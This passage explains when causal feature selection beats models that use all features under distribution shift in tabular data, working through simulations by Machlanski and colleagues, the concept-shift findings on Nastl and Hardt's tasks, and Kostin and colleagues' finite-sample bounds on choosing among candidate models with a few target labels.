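Nastl and Hardt explain that, in theory, causal coefficients minimise the largest possible error when the other variables may change by any amount, provided that the rule for the label stays the same and the dataset contains all the label's direct causes. Another model may do better in a test environment that is much milder than this worst case. Nastl and Hardt confirmed in simulations that causal features have the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They conclude that their results do not contradict the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tabular data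 of this kind.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the role of the shift with a small simulation:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all the features did better than one on x alone. When s was −1, it did worse.

We can work out where the ranking changes. Let there be one feature r, independent of x, with mean 0, variance 1 and b = 1, and let the noise have variance 1. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors are:

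| s in the test environment | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The extra feature has to lose more than half of its original effect before removing it would make the model more accurate. In a test environment with s = 0.75, the relation has changed and the larger model has become less accurate, but it is still more accurate than the causal model.

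As written, the equation includes r in the rule for y, so it describes a changing rule rather than the spurious correlation in the three original graphs. But the result is similar when the label causes the feature. In the earlier S → Y → V example, where all noise variances equal 1, suppose that V = k·Y + u in the test environment, with k = 1 in training. A model that uses both features does better than one that uses S alone until k falls below about 0.38.

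If the correlations in a dataset weaken only slightly between environments, models that use noisy features will score better, and a method that ignores those features will appear to have failed. Machlanski and colleagues cite a condition proposed by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo in 2024 that a spurious correlation must reverse before a benchmark can show the advantage of a causal model. In the two examples here, a large enough weakening is sufficient, without a reversal. Either way, we need to know how far the correlations shift before we can interpret the ranking. The simulated test environments of 2018 and 2020 include complete reversals, so they meet the condition.

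Some evidence suggests that the shifts in the real datasets are mild. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show each feature's concept shift, meaning how much its relation to the label changes between environments. They chose the three tasks with the largest reported gaps between causal and all-feature models: income, public health insurance and voting. Many non-causal features in these tasks showed little or no shift, so there was no reason to exclude them from a model.

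This explanation fits the three tasks, but Machlanski and colleagues selected them because the all-feature models had done especially well on them, so the explanation may not fit the other 13. More generally, they argue that a non-causal relation can be stable across the environments in a study even if it would not be stable everywhere. Symptoms, for example, are effects of an illness but often still predict it well in another hospital.

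### When the relation between features and label changes

The same plots point to a more serious problem for the stability assumption. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal showed the largest shifts. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age, personal income, and difficulties with sight or memory in the insurance task. Machlanski and colleagues argue that a true causal mechanism should not change in this way, so either the classification is wrong or the data lack important common causes.

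The plots give one value per feature, and if this value describes the relation between the label and that feature alone, it can also change while the rule stays the same. Suppose that Y = S₁ + S₂ + e, where both features have variance 1. The slope of Y on S₁ alone is 1 plus the correlation between S₁ and S₂, so it is 1.5 in an environment where the correlation is 0.5, and 0.5 in one where the correlation is −0.5. Both features are stable, and a regression on both has the same coefficients in either environment.

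To test the stability assumption, we would have to compare cases with the same values of all the recorded features. Suppose 60% of people with a certain education, job and age earn more than $50,000 in one state, but only 40% of people with the same profile do in another. Then P(Y | features) differs between the states, so the shift is not a covariate shift.

Such a change can happen without a new causal mechanism. In the example with the missing cause U, the rule Y = S + U + e was the same in both environments. But P(Y | S) changed in the data. The average label for any given S rose by 2 because U was higher and the dataset did not contain it.

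This limits what the methods in the simulations can achieve. Weights that depend only on the features do not change P(Y | features) in the training data, so a perfectly decorrelated model could ignore every noisy feature and still be wrong about a new state. Measuring a missing cause, or collecting a few labels from the new environment, would help more.

Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature's relation to the label was stable before including it in the causal set. Such a check would have made the study a better test of the theory, because the theory predicts good results only when the mechanism is stable. But the check requires labels from several environments. An analyst with only one training environment, as in the stable prediction problem, would have to rely on background knowledge, as Nastl and Hardt did.

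### Using a few labels from the new environment

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods based on stable relations often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not contain enough information to identify the stable features, and even when they do, those features may predict the label poorly in the target environment.

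One example is a skin cancer model that has to work in a population with a different skin tone. The causes of the disease are safe features to use. One group of symptoms depends on skin tone and would be misleading, while another may look the same in both populations. If it does, a model that includes it will be more accurate than one based on causes alone. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to these two models but can't determine which is better.

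A few labelled cases from the new population might. Kostin and colleagues study this problem for linear regression, with plenty of training data and a small labelled sample from the new environment. They prove that an algorithm can reliably benefit from a list of candidate models if the best one beats the others by a margin of at least about

log(number of candidates) / n,

where n is the number of labelled cases from the new environment. The result also requires enough training data to estimate each model well, and a limit on how far the distribution of the features shifts. When the margin is smaller than this, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better model, even with two candidates and unlimited training data.

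The margin also depends on how we choose among the candidates. If we pick the one with the lowest error on the n new cases, the margin may have to be on the order of 1/√n. Ignoring constants and the number of candidates, that is 0.1 for 100 cases, compared with roughly 0.01 for the algorithm that Kostin and colleagues propose.

They also show that large changes in the causal mechanisms produce large margins in linear models. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when the wrong model makes the largest errors and a small sample is enough to identify it. After a mild shift, the candidates have similar errors, and a few labelled cases may not be enough to tell which is better.
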